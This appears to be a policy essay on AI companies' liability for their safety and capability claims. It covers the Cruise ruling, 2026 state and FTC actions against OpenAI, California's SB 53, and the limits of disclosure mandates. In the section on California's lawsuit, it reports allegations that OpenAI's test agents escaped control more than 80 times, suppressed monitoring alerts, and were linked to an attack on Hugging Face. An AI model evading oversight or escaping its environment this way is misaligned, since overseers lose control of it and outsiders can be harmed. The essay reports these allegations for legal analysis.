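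The main example involves Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and it did not disclose the dragging. The company also had to report what had happened to state and federal regulators, and the full account became public after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued. In March 2025 a federal judge compared the two accounts and let key claims proceed, finding the differences sufficient for the investors to argue that the public statements were false and that the company knew it. The ruling did not decide whether Cruise or General Motors had committed fraud.

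The same judge ruled that Cruise's description of its cars as "Level 4" could support a claim but "fully driverless" could not. An engineering standard defines Level 4, so the court could measure the cars against that definition. A reasonable investor would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

California and New York keep some of the new records confidential. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries, so journalists and customers cannot compare them with developers' public claims, though the state's lawyers can. METR made a similar comparison when it read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

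### The 2026 actions over safety statements

Until 2026 most cases concerned products that didn't work as advertised. This year regulators turned to what leading developers say about safety.

| Who acted | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT | Lawsuit |
| FTC, confirmed September 30 | Risks to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | Investigation, with no charges announced |
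| Eight states, October 14 | OpenAI, over the safety of ChatGPT | Eight separate lawsuits |
| California, November 16 | OpenAI, over the safety of its model testing | Lawsuit |

The FTC's investigation is the least advanced of these. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency opened it in the summer. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios report, based on an unnamed source, that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards as well as some marketing materials. If that is right, the FTC could compare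 what the companies advertised with what they knew. A subpoena demands evidence and implies no finding against either company.

The eight state suits came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and appropriate for young people without adequately disclosing that it could reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage unhealthy relationships. They want penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) adds that they want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. That demand goes far beyond correcting misleading claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri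 answered that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

Florida's attorney general makes the more serious charge that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That is an accusation of deceit, and Florida will need internal records to prove it.

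In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments strong enough to hold the models. Outsiders can seldom check such assurances about test conditions. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

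OpenAI denies being indifferent. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* quotes an email in which Pusateri wrote that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. Anthropic's similar incidents support the point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but they do not answer the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were untrue.

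Enforcers can also overstate their claims. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which readers could take to mean 80 cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed attacks. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when it filed.

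The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each person who received a misleading assurance, the total could be enormous. An order on how OpenAI tests its models may matter more to the company than either amount.

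### Does liability discourage candour?

Soon after California passed SB 53, a commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another participant, tlevin, answered that the good-faith exception makes honest speakers hard to punish. The commenter replied that silence is still safer, especially for someone whose honest opinion is unpopular. tlevin then pointed out that the law requires developers to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, so they cannot stay silent. The commenter accepted that this may offset the harm overall, but not in interviews and blog posts, where nobody has to say anything.

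California's suit gives the objection some force. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own disclosures, including its count of loss-of-control incidents and its report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another laboratory could conclude that it is safest to say little in incident reports. But the state alleges that the admissions contradict earlier reassurances, not that the admissions themselves broke the law. A company that had promised less would have much less to fear from admitting a failure.

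The evidence on how companies have reacted is mixed. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents that promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters also notes that AI companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. Fear of liability could explain this reluctance, but so could the ordinary wish to avoid bad publicity, which predates SB 53.

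The clearer risk is that liability makes companies vague. In the Cruise case, the precise term was the one that could support a lawsuit, and Pao and colleagues conclude that plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements. They add that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. A company that follows this advice will replace "blocked 496 of 500 requests in our test" with "we take safety seriously", and its readers will learn less.

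The general rules give developers a better option, which is to make narrow claims and keep dated test records for them. Such a record substantiates the claim and is good evidence that it was reasonable under SB 53. Pao and colleagues recommend writing down the factual basis for each claim before making it. Liability is therefore a poor reason to avoid specific claims when the evidence is good. It does encourage vagueness when the evidence is weak, and only a duty to publish specific results can prevent that.

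### Why required disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues studied laws that require developers to disclose their training data and identified three gaps between the laws and their aims. Most of their argument also applies to safety reporting, which is a broader subject.

Legislators often require information that cannot serve the law's stated purpose. For example, a developer might have to say whether its training data includes personal information. But people who want to know whether the data includes their own names would need a way to search it, which no current law provides. Capability claims have the same gap. Shen and colleagues found no law that directly requires developers to show that they kept benchmark questions out of their training data.

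Enforcement is also a weakness. AI policymakers often compare disclosure to nutrition labels on food, so Shen and colleagues examined how well those labels work. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies responsible for food labels later stopped doing random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's training data law, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. A developer that discloses honestly may also give evidence to copyright holders, so it can be rational to say little and risk a small penalty.

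SB 53 does better on some of these points. It names an enforcer, bans false statements and requires developers to keep what they redact. But the attorney general still needs technical staff to find out whether a statement is false. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, concludes that California will have to become better able to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

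Even accurate disclosure may change nothing. Shen and colleagues cite research in which most people found mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful, and a warning that transparency can give the illusion of reform. A 200-page transparency report is of little direct use to a parent choosing a chatbot, but it helps if a reviewer, journalist or rival checks the product page against it.
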